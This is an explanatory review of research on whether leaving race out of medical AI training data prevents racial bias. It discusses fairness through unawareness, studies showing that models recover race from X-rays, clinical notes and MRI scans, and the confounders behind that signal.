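# Does removing race from medical training data remove racial bias?

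## What it means to remove race from medical data

Medical AI is software that estimates, from a patient's scans, notes or test results, whether a disease is present or how likely it is to develop. It can make more mistakes for some racial groups than for others. Developers have often tried to prevent this by leaving race out of the data, but this mostly doesn't work. Removing race stops a model from treating two otherwise identical patients differently because of their recorded race. However, software can still infer race from scans and notes, and a model can make more errors for some groups whether or not it uses that information. Removing race sometimes makes predictions worse for minority patients.

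People often merge three questions, though a yes to one doesn't answer the others. They are whether software can infer a patient's race from a medical image, whether a diagnostic model uses that information, and whether the model's errors affect racial groups unequally.

### How an image model learns

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical case. The team collected 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, along with the radiologists' reports. Labeling that many images by hand was impractical, so they wrote a program that searched the summary of each report for phrases about 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a fracture, and marked each one present, absent or uncertain. Each label is therefore a program's interpretation of what a radiologist wrote, and only indirect evidence of disease. The program marked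 pneumonia as present in 4,576 studies in the training set and uncertain in 15,658.

The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable weights. Its input is an X-ray, represented as a grid of 320 by 320 pixels. The first and by far the larger part of the network, the encoder, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. A final prediction layer combines the features into a probability p for each of the 14 observations. For each observation, the training software computes a penalty, which is −log p if the label is "present" and −log(1 − p) if it is "absent", so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. The software processes 16 images at a time, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and goes through the whole collection three times. Nobody specifies which features the encoder should compute, so any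 pattern in the pixels that lowers the penalty can become one.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the software calls the patient positive.

This procedure does not use race, and neither does the one behind the other large public collection. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes that collection as 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital, again with 14 labels that language software derived from the reports. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, observe that most deep-learning research in medicine has ignored age, sex and racial identity as variables. The usual image model is therefore a race-neutral model (one fitted without race as an input) by default, because no one included race in the first place.

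### Four acts that go by one name

"Removing race" can mean at least four things.

If a hospital doesn't record patients' race, developers can't feed it to a model, but they also can't compare the model's errors across racial groups. Even critics of race in medical formulas don't go this far. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) want to keep race in descriptive statistics, where it helps expose inequities, but want far more caution about using it in tools that guide treatment.

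A developer can keep the record and drop race from the model's inputs. With a spreadsheet of patients this means deleting a column.

A developer can also delete race from text. In a pipeline like the Stanford one, this would change almost nothing, because the labeling program looks only for phrases about the 14 observations and would ignore the words "African-American". It matters when the model learns from the text itself. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed words such as "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from 4.2 million nursing notes from hospitals in Boston and New York. In the New York notes, they also removed area codes, neighborhoods and hospital names that indicated race. Models trained on the redacted notes could still tell Black patients from White ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. (AUROC here is the probability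 that a model scores a random Black patient above a random White one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A group of 42 physicians, given the same redacted notes, could not tell them apart accurately.

Some of the cues were medical conditions, with sickle cell anemia, asthma and diabetes pointing to Black patients. Others depended more on who wrote the notes and what they noticed. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness pointed to White patients, though nurses should record these on any skin. The word "husband" appeared more often in notes on White women, even when the researchers counted only married women. The Boston model still predicted race well above chance after the researchers also removed the strongest predictors. In a simulation, models trained on redacted notes reproduced existing bias in treatment decisions.

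The most ambitious form of removal is erasure, which means altering the images, the training or the features until no model can predict race from them. This is much harder than deleting a column from a dataset, and it is a research problem. A later section covers how far it succeeds.

### Fairness through unawareness

Only one of these acts is a requirement of the rule that computer scientists know as fairness through unawareness, and it is the dropping of race as an input. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the standard definition: an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use any protected attribute in reaching its decisions. Write A for the protected attribute, here race, X for everything else known about the patient, and Ŷ for the prediction. The rule then demands

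Ŷ = f(X), rather than Ŷ = f(X, A).

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) state the same condition for pairs of people. If two patients match on every unprotected feature, they must get the same decision, whatever their race. They call this anti-classification, a legal term, and mention that some researchers favor stricter versions that also restrict proxies, meaning inputs from which someone could infer race.

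The plain version of fairness through unawareness only bars race as an explicit input to the model. The hospital may still record race and use the record to check the model. This version requires cutting the word "Black" from a nursing note only if the note is an input. The model may also use an X-ray from which race can be recovered, because the input X can be anything. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) state in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that X may be an image. A chest X-ray model that takes in only pixels therefore satisfies fairness through unawareness, even if no one has checked its errors.

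#### The case for it

The rule is easy to check, since anyone can read the list of inputs. It also guarantees that no line in the formula assigns a worse score to a patient for being Black. This guarantee matters legally in the United States. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that courts there presume a government decision suspect if it rests explicitly on race, though the government can sometimes justify one. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) records the common claim that the rule avoids "disparate treatment", a legal term that covers both decisions explicitly based on a protected attribute and intentional discrimination.

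Coots, Linn and colleagues report in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that many researchers also worry that including a race term in a formula makes race seem biologically meaningful and encourages racialized treatment. Vyas and colleagues argue that because geneticists keep finding more variation within racial groups than between them, a gap in outcomes between Black and White patients more probably reflects the effects of racism, such as chronic stress, than a difference in bodies. In their view, a formula that adjusts for race then treats the effects of racism as a natural difference.

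Many clinical calculators, which are short equations that turn a few measurements into a risk score, include race. One heart-failure score adds three points for any patient who is not Black. This rates Black patients as lower risk and could steer care away from them, and the American Heart Association offered no rationale for the adjustment. A kidney-stone score also added three points, out of 13, for patients who were not Black, but when other researchers tested it on new patients, the race term did not predict stones.

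*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces the campaign to remove race from medical calculators. At least 42 calculators use race or ethnicity. Medical students led the first efforts to reconsider them, and the movement grew after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from their equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a cesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from their calculators for thoracic surgery and fractures from osteoporosis, arguing that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

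The case against careless race terms is strong. A calculator has perhaps ten inputs, and removing the race term visibly changes what it computes. An image model has no race term to remove, so it is unclear how far the case applies to image models.

#### The classic objection

The best-known argument against the rule comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. An appendix, the "Catalog of Evils", lists ways to discriminate, including one that gets around what they call "fairness through blindness". A decision maker who may not test for group membership can test for something practically equivalent, which they call a redundant encoding. In one of their online advertising examples, deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and the sex he is interested in would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had predicted this from his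 friends' profiles. Dwork and colleagues stress that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect without anyone recognizing that they exist.

"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes replacing the practice of ignoring group membership with a public, openly debated measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, and a rule that similar people must have similar chances of each outcome. The "awareness" in the title refers to that measure. Building it may take human insight into how members of different groups compare, which is the kind of knowledge that ignoring group membership discards.

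The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that redundant encodings are common because many features that each weakly predict a group can together predict it well. If the average of a feature differs by a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size, guessing the group from that feature succeeds 52 percent of the time. With n independent features of this kind, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.05√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A hundred features give 69 percent and a thousand give 94 percent. A 320-by-320 X-ray has 102,400 pixels. Neighboring pixels are far from independent, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but an image that size can clearly still contain many weak predictors of race. Gichoya and colleagues recovered race from X-rays with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

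The objection has two limits. *Classification* concedes that a small set of carefully chosen inputs may contain no good stand-in for race, so dropping race can hide it from a ten-item calculator but not from an image model. More important, the argument shows only that a model could reconstruct race, not that it does. Training rewards whatever lowers the penalty, so it encourages a model to encode and use race only if race helps predict the label after the model has accounted for the visible signs of disease. Whether this is true of diagnostic models is an empirical question that the theory from 2011 can't settle.

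Removing race can also introduce unfairness when a stand-in for it remains in the data. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose customers differ in how aggressively they drive, U. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars more than other people do, but drive no more aggressively. In a simple linear model, where A is race, the preference for red cars is X = aA + bU and the accident rate is Y = cU. An insurer who has both X and A can solve for U = (X − aA)/b and base prices on driving alone. Without A, the insurer can only base prices on X, so members of that group pay extra for a color preference. The insurer has complied with fairness through unawareness by ignoring race, but has introduced an unfairness. Medicine has similar problems, including aggregation bias, the error that comes from fitting one model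 to groups in which the same inputs imply different outcomes.

Under American law, a rule can be discriminatory even if it never mentions race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an employer's requirement of a high-school diploma because it shut out most Black workers and had little to do with the job. The company's motive made no difference. But this "disparate impact" test applies only in certain areas, such as employment and housing, and only to disparities that lack a justification.

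### Race as a recorded category

All the experiments in this field depend on a column that records each patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, formed partly by how other people see a person and partly by how the person identifies, and they separate it from genetic ancestry. In their work and that of others, the column contains self-reported race, which is the category that a patient gives or a hospital records.

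The racial categories in medical data are coarse. American clinicians and researchers typically use a federal list of five races and two ethnicities. Vyas and colleagues find no guidance on what a doctor should enter for a patient with a White mother and a Black father, or on whether a Dominican woman who identifies as both Black and Hispanic should get two race corrections. Researchers simplify the categories further. Adam and colleagues kept only Black and White patients because the other groups were too small. An earlier team used notes from the same Boston database but put everyone who wasn't White into one category. Its model predicted race with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.83 for Adam and colleagues' model. The methods also differed, but Adam and colleagues attributed much of the gap to the combined category. A low score for race prediction can therefore result from poor categories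 rather than from a lack of information about race in the data.

Recorded race is roughly the right information for checking whether a model fails Black patients more often, because unequal treatment follows from how people are classified. It is a poor guide to anyone's genes.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a model checks X-rays for a disease in two groups of 1,000 patients each. In each group, 100 patients have the disease, and the same cut-off score applies to everyone.

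| | Diseased, called positive | Diseased, called healthy | Healthy, called positive | Healthy, called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| Group B | 60 | 40 | 45 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model labels positive, which is 80 percent in Group A and 60 percent in Group B. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it labels positive, which is 10 percent in Group A and 5 percent in Group B. Labeling a diseased patient healthy is called underdiagnosis, and it happens to 40 percent of diseased patients in Group B, twice the rate in Group A. This gap would not be visible from overall accuracy, which is 89 percent in Group A and 91.5 percent in Group B. Accuracy is higher in Group B because most patients are healthy and the model produces fewer false positives there.

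AUROC can also hide a difference in how often a model misses sick patients in each group, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold. If the model scored everyone in Group B slightly lower than comparable patients in Group A, the ranking within each group would be unchanged and the two AUROCs would be identical, but at a shared threshold the model would miss more of the sick patients in Group B.

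A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens. Of all patients to whom it gives a 30 percent risk, about 30 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. *Classification* warns that a model can be calibrated for a population but not for the groups within it. Suppose 100 patients from Group A and 100 from Group B all receive a score of 30 percent, and 60 of the 200 are ill. The score is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 20 of the ill patients are in Group A and 40 are in Group B, the score overestimates the risk for Group A and underestimates it for Group B.

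## How accurately models recover race from medical images

Training a model to predict race from X-rays directly tests whether they contain information about race. Gichoya and colleagues ran this test on nine datasets, and most later papers on the subject respond to their paper.

Three of the datasets contain chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in total. Two are the Stanford and Boston collections from the previous section, and the third comes from Emory University in Atlanta. Three more contain chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of cross-sections, from 254 to 560 patients each. The other three contain mammograms (27,160 patients), side views of the neck (997) and hand X-rays (691). The share of Black patients ranges from about 5 percent in the Stanford X-rays to 72 percent in the Emory CT scans.

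Training a race classifier is almost the same as training a diagnostic model. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs and gave it a new prediction layer that outputs probabilities for Asian, Black and White. They labeled each image with the patient's self-reported race. The networks came from a public software package, so anyone able to train a pneumonia detector could do the same.

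For the Boston and Stanford X-rays, the team trained on 60 percent of the patients, tuned the settings on 10 percent and tested on the remaining 30 percent. They then tested each chest X-ray model on images from the other two hospitals, because a model can do well on images from its own hospital by learning something specific to that hospital. For example, if one hospital X-rayed most of its Black patients on a particular machine, a model could learn to recognize the machine, which wouldn't help at another hospital.

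In the event, accuracy on chest X-rays fell only a little.

| Images | AUROC, same source as training | AUROC, different source |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | no test |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | no test |
| Mammogram, whole exam | 0.81 | no test |

The chest X-ray figures measure how well the model separates one racial group from the others, and an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98 percent of its predictions are correct. The lowest results on outside data, at 0.91, were for Asian patients at Emory, who make up under 4 percent of the patients there. The CT figures average the predictions over all the slices in a scan. On single slices, the model scored 0.92 on data from the same source as its training data and 0.80 to 0.83 on data from other sources. The hand X-ray result is the least certain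 because it is based on about 140 test patients, its confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 0.89, and Gichoya and colleagues report the result as 0.91 elsewhere in the paper.

### Body size, breast density and disease

Radiologists know of no obvious sign of race on an X-ray, so the study looked for indirect cues. Black and White patients in the United States differ on average in build, breast density and which diseases they have, and a model could infer race from any of these. The study tested each cue by training a simple model to predict race from it without any images.

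Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 together with age, while the image model scored 0.81 on the same mammograms. The 14 diagnostic labels gave at most 0.61 in Boston and 0.57 at Stanford. For the Emory patients, the best of three statistical models combining age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65, while the image models exceeded 0.95.

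Gichoya and colleagues also controlled for some possible explanations of how models recover race. Among patients in the same body-mass index band, image models still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Among Boston X-rays labeled "no finding", the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.95. Bone density was another possible explanation, since Black patients on average have denser bones. The team capped the brightness of every image at 60 percent, which flattens the brightest areas, such as bone. The AUROC for Black patients stayed at 0.96 in Boston and 0.94 at Stanford, though the team could not check how much bone remained visible.

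These tests show that the recorded variables can't account for the result, but more detailed information of the same kind might account for some of it. Body-mass index is a single number, while a chest X-ray shows where fat and muscle lie. The 14 labels don't record how severe a disease is. A model could therefore learn more about a patient's build and health from the pixels than the hospital recorded. Gichoya and colleagues concede that a combination of such features could be partly responsible.

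A model trained on Boston data with an equal distribution of disease reached an AUROC of only 0.75. This figure is seldom quoted, and it appears in a summary table without any discussion in the text. At face value, it suggests that differences in disease supply a good part of the signal. That conflicts with the "no finding" result, where the model had little visible disease to use and did about as well as it did on all patients. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a small enough training set would lower the score by itself, but the two results remain unreconciled. Even 0.75 is well above chance, but anyone who cites the 0.98 as free of disease effects ought to mention the lower figure.

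### Degrading the images

The team then damaged the Boston X-rays in various ways to see what it would take to get rid of the signal.

Banerjee and colleagues filtered X-rays to test which parts of the image reveal race. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry the outlines of the heart and ribs to very fine ones that carry texture. A low-pass filter removes the fine waves and blurs the image, while a high-pass filter removes the broad waves and leaves faint texture. The team trained and tested new models on the filtered images. With low-pass filtering, accuracy held up until little more than a blur remained. With high-pass filtering, it held up even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. When the team kept only the very broadest and very finest waves, the models still scored 0.82 for White patients, compared with 0.91 under the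 mildest filters. The information about race is therefore not confined to anatomy at one scale or to fine texture.

Performance fell gradually as the team shrank the images. AUROCs were about 0.95 or higher at 160 by 160 pixels, 0.90 to 0.92 at 80 by 80, and 0.81 to 0.84 at 40 by 40. At 4 by 4, which is sixteen gray squares, they were still 0.63 to 0.66. That is about what the team got from age, sex, disease and build without any image, and sixteen squares may be enough to reveal a patient's size. The 80 by 80 result is more telling because it shows that a model can predict race well without fine detail.

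Gichoya and colleagues divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid to find out where the information about race lies. Models trained with any one square blacked out still reached an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 for White patients. This rules out the explanation that technicians' markers in a corner of the image give race away. Training on a single square, enlarged to full size, gave 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row and as little as 0.60 for the bottom row. The researchers describe one ninth of the image as almost as good as the whole in most cases, which is accurate for the top row but overstates the results for the other two.

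In other tests, the team hid parts of the X-rays. One model's AUROC was 0.93 to 0.94 on whole X-rays, 0.85 to 0.87 with the lungs hidden, and 0.68 to 0.74 with only the lungs visible. The team also used heat maps to find the pixels that most influenced each prediction. When they covered those regions, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Adding noise reduced the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

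These last drops are hard to interpret because in the covering, noise and blurring tests, the team gave altered images to a model trained on normal X-rays. A poor score may mean only that the model wasn't trained on such images. In the filtering, shrinking and grid tests, the team trained a new model on the altered images. The low-pass filter also blurs images, and models trained on its output did well.

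The tests suggest that X-rays contain information about race in many regions and at different scales. Many weak predictors adding up would produce this pattern, as in the previous section's arithmetic. This also explains why the team never found the feature responsible. The next section examines possible features, including scanner settings and overall pixel brightness.

### Limits of the study

Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict race from medical images. The models' success proves that the images contain this information, but not that a model trained to find pneumonia would pick it up or use it. The main experiments therefore cannot show that diagnostic AI is racially biased, though people often cite the work as evidence that it is. Gichoya and colleagues state that they established no new disparity in how well AI performs by race. In the same discussion, however, they write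 that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, based on other people's findings of unequal errors.

The chest X-ray models covered only Asian, Black and White patients, and the other models covered only Black and White patients. The team left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded the category inconsistently. Race was unknown for 15 percent of the Boston patients and 28 percent of the Stanford patients.

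The claim that doctors cannot identify a patient's race from medical images is plausible, but it rests on a common belief among radiologists. The study did not test how accurately radiologists could do this.

### Studies that found a weaker signal

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported a much lower score for predicting race. Its data came from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital, 9 percent of them Black. The model distinguished Black patients from others with an AUROC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Age alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61, so the researchers suspected that the model was exploiting a correlation between race and other attributes.

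Gichoya and colleagues replied that the Michigan team's method could have hurt performance, because the team had adapted a network trained on the Boston and Stanford X-rays and the two sets of labels may not have matched. Gichoya's group had no access to the Michigan images, so they couldn't check. Their reply is not very convincing, because adapting the same network worked well for predicting sex (0.96) and obesity (0.91).

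The small dataset is a better explanation for the AUROC of 0.66 that Jabbour and colleagues report for race. Their reported proportions imply that the training set contained roughly 75 Black patients, compared with more than 5,000 in the Boston one. Their model also did poorly on age, with an AUROC of 0.72, while models they trained on the larger Boston and Stanford collections reached 0.90 and 0.95. The test set had only about two dozen Black patients, so the race result is weak evidence against results from hundreds of thousands of images.

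Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models on 99,909 heart ultrasound videos from Stanford. The models predicted race with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 on other Stanford patients, and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The same approach predicted sex more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai.

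The researchers suspected that the models were inferring race from other traits, and tested this by tying race to sex in the training data. When the share of men was the same among White and non-White patients, the AUROC for race was 0.57. As the researchers raised the share of men among White patients and of women among non-White patients toward 100 percent, the AUROC rose toward 0.84, the AUROC for predicting sex, because the model was in effect telling men from women. A list of each patient's other illnesses, with no video, predicted race with an AUROC of 0.62, about the same as videos from a single angle at Cedars-Sinai.

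This is persuasive for heart ultrasound, because so little signal remains once the sexes are balanced. It is less persuasive for X-rays, where age, sex, disease and build together predicted race with a score of 0.65, while the images scored over 0.95. Resolution is unlikely to explain the difference, because the ultrasound videos were 112 by 112 pixels and X-rays shrunk even further still scored 0.90 or more. Heart ultrasounds may contain less information about race. Duffy and colleagues say they can't generalize their results to other kinds of image.

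In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's ability to predict race from chest X-rays depends on patients' sex and age. They trained a model at Stanford to tell White patients from everyone else, then tested it on groups of Boston patients in which the share of women among White patients, and of men among non-White patients, ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The AUROC fell from about 0.93 at one end to 0.87 at the other. In a similar test with age, it fell to 0.85. They conclude that models may predict race mainly through other traits, but their figures suggest these traits play a smaller role, because the model kept most of its accuracy even with the least favorable mix of patients.

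### Eyes, tissue slides and MRI

Photographs of the retina are an easier case because pigment is visible in them. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Not Color Blind*, used 4,095 such photographs of 245 Black and White premature infants. A model predicted parent-reported race almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.999 per image. On this measure, 1 is perfect and the chance level depends on the relative sizes of the groups.

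Another test used vessel maps, which are gray drawings of the blood vessels that a separate program traces from the photograph. Researchers had assumed that tracing removes pigment, but the model still scored 0.938 per image and 0.995 per infant. The team then made every vessel equally bright, and then thinned every vessel to a single pixel, and the models still did better than chance. When the team kept only the darkest values, which left an image that looks entirely black to a person, the models scored at least 0.945 per infant. The experiment can't show whether the vessels of Black and White infants differ or the tracing program draws them differently on darker backgrounds, and the test group had only 70 infants.

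The largest study so far used microscope images of tissue, and its models recovered race much less accurately. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. For each of 25 organs, they trained a model to predict race from the features produced by an existing pathology image encoder, whose weights they left unchanged. The AUROC averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.53 for the pancreas, which is close to chance, to 0.79 for skin. Stomach and colon tissue reached 0.78 and 0.76, so skin pigment can't be the whole explanation.

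Some of the signal came from the mix of patients in the data. Giving each racial group equal weight in training lowered the average score to 0.64, and scores fell for every organ. When Chen and colleagues trained on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, the score for skin fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Their five racial categories also included a mixed "Other" group, and a catch-all category can lower such scores, as the previous section described.

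In pathology, a model can guess race by identifying the hospital that sent a slide. The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public archive of slides from many hospitals whose patient populations differ in racial makeup. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021) reports that models can identify the hospital even after software evens out differences in staining. When the researchers put all of each hospital's slides in either the training set or the test set, accuracy at predicting demographic features fell, though only slightly for most features. Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, which reduces this problem.

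Models can also predict race from MRI scans, though these results come from smaller groups. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR*, predicted race with high accuracy from MRI scans of the heart and less accurately from outlines of the heart alone, so most of the difference seems to lie in the image rather than in the heart's shape. For breast MRI, *An Investigation Into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* (2023) reports an accuracy of 60 to 70 percent, where guessing would give 50. The models used hand-designed measurements of features such as shape and texture, so even a model that never processes the raw pixels can get some information about race.

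*To which reference class do you belong?* (2024) describes models that predict race from scores showing how far a person's brain measurements differ from those of a reference population. Small samples are a weakness in this area. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) reports that one of its datasets, which is widely used in Alzheimer's research, includes only 84 Black participants, too few for reliable results on race.

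### Records without a race field

Ordinary medical records, like images, reveal race even when no one has entered it. Anonymized records often lack race, which researchers need in order to study how disease and treatment differ between groups. In *RIDDLE*, Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) therefore trained neural networks to estimate it from a patient's history of diagnoses, and the networks did better than older statistical methods. In the nursing notes that Adam and colleagues redacted, tone also affected the model's predictions. In several cases, adding a kind remark about the patient's family switched the prediction from Black to White.

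## What in an image reveals race

Tests so far have ruled out several simple cues but have not identified the one that models use. Researchers mainly suspect three sources: the patient's body, the diseases visible in the image, and the way staff and machines produce the image. What would be lost by removing race depends on which of these matters most.

If the racial signal comes from machine settings, hospitals could standardize them or developers could correct for them, with little loss of medical information. If it comes from the body, removing it means altering the anatomy in the image that a diagnosis depends on. The hardest case is a signal that comes from disease, because a model can't diagnose a condition once its signs are erased. The developers' only option would then be to choose training patients so that each disease is equally common in every racial group.

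These sources overlap. A very ill patient often gets an X-ray in bed from a portable machine, so illness affects how the image looks. A larger patient needs more radiation, so body size affects the machine's settings.

### Counting shades of gray

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a model could identify race from an X-ray's shades of gray without knowing how they were arranged. They collected 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from three American academic health centers and the public Boston collection. For each X-ray, their software calculated the percentage of pixels in each shade of gray. The resulting list might show that 2 percent of the pixels are a certain dark gray, but not where those pixels are.

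The team trained models to distinguish Black patients from White patients, or from everyone else, using only these lists. The best AUROC was 0.77, from a method that adds up many small decision trees. A neural network reached 0.69. The lists also differed between racial groups by more than chance would explain, but this is less informative than the AUROC because, with nearly 300,000 images, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

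Burns and colleagues had suspected that an X-ray reveals race through its gray levels and not through the physical structures it shows. Their result supports this only in part. A model given only the gray levels scores 0.77, which is surprisingly high, but models that use the whole image reach 0.97 or more, so the arrangement of the pixels must add a great deal.

Gray levels also depend on the body. Dense tissue absorbs more radiation and looks brighter, and a large patient leaves less black background in the frame. Exposure, X-ray tube voltage and later contrast processing change the gray levels too. A list of counts combines all these effects, so the experiment can't separate anatomy from imaging technique.

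According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, which covers ways to make medical images anonymous, models can still recognize race in photographs of images displayed on a screen. The signal therefore doesn't depend on an exact pattern of pixel values.

### Views and machine settings

Chest X-rays come in a few standard views. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam enters through the back. If the patient is too ill to stand, staff aim the beam at the front of the chest, often with a portable machine, and the heart looks larger in the image. Lateral views show the chest from the side.

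Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2021 that their results weren't explained by differences in how hospitals image patients of different races, because their models also worked on X-rays from other hospitals. But this only rules out practices specific to one hospital. If hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, and racial groups differ in how sick they are when they arrive, a model could learn the link between machine type and race in Boston and use it in Atlanta.

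William Lotter tested the role of technique directly in a 2024 paper, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest X-rays*. He trained models to predict race from the Stanford and Boston collections, then altered test images in software and measured how the predictions changed. He varied the window width, which is the range of X-ray intensities that the software spreads between black and white. A narrower window gives harsher contrast. He also varied the field of view, which is how much of the patient the image shows.

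Both alterations shifted the models' race scores, even though the patients were the same. Race scores also differed between views, and the racial groups differed in their mix of views, so the view by itself carries some information about race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) call view position a major contributor to race prediction and leave out lateral images because of Lotter's findings.

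These simulations show that the models are sensitive to technique, but not that technique accounts for most of their accuracy. Changing the field of view also changes how large the patient looks, so a model that had learned to infer race from chest size would also respond to that change.

Lotter also studied underdiagnosis. Other researchers had found that chest X-ray models classify sick Black patients as healthy more often than sick White patients. Lotter reduced this gap by replacing the shared threshold with a separate one for each view. The method never uses the patient's race.

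Suppose, for example, that a model using one threshold for all images detects 90 percent of sick patients on portable X-rays but only 60 percent on standing ones, because most of the portable X-rays in its training data showed disease. In Group A, 70 percent of the sick patients have portable X-rays, and in Group B 40 percent do. The model then detects 81 percent of the sick patients in Group A and 72 percent in Group B, even though its detection rate for each type of X-ray is the same in both groups. If developers set a separate threshold for each type so that the model detects 80 percent of sick patients on both, the gap disappears.

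In this example, the model never infers anyone's race. Some of the unequal errors that people attribute to race recognition may therefore come from how a model handles different views. Correcting those errors doesn't make race any harder to recover from the images.

### Separating the machine from the body

Researchers have tried to separate the two sources in brain MRI. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* describes a system that splits each scan into an image that preserves the shape of the brain and suppresses the effects of the scanner, and a list of 512 numbers describing the contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. The team trained models to distinguish Black from White participants from the whole scan or from either part alone.

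On three datasets, models predicted race from the anatomy images with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.90, and from the contrast numbers with 0.50 to 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5. The difference grew when the team trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. Anatomy still gave 0.82 to 0.99, while contrast fell to 0.53 or lower in four of the six tests. Most of the information about race in brain MRI therefore seems to lie in the anatomy, with the scanner adding a weak signal that is specific to each dataset.

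The split is imperfect. Given the anatomy images, a simple model could still identify which of 15 groups of scanners and settings had produced them with 42.5 percent accuracy, compared with 6.7 percent by chance. The contrast models were also smaller, which may have lowered their scores. But the anatomy models did well on scans from other machines, where a model that relied on leftover scanner traces should have done badly.

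The paper warns that evening out scanner differences is therefore unlikely to remove signs of race from brain scans, and that removing anatomical variation indiscriminately could suppress information doctors need.

Heart MRI also supports an anatomical explanation. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the heart study from the previous section, used scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched by age and sex. All the scans came from one scanner at one British site, with the same imaging sequence. Models still predicted race with an accuracy of 0.959, which differences between hospitals, scanners or views can't explain.

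To find the signal, the team made heat maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction and inspected the map for every test image. The most influential region was in the heart in only 6 percent of images. It was in other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42 percent, and on image artifacts in 50 percent. Some of these artifacts are faint echoes of the skin and fat that the imaging machine repeats across the picture, so they still contain information about the patient's body.

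The researchers then checked the maps by editing the images and training new models on them. Accuracy was still 0.913 when they blurred the heart, but fell to 0.554, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, when they cropped the images tightly around it. Most of the usable signal was evidently outside the heart. The result from the cropped images probably understates the signal in the heart, because models trained only on hand-drawn outlines of the heart reached 0.742. A few hundred training subjects may have been too few for a model to learn the same information from the cropped images.

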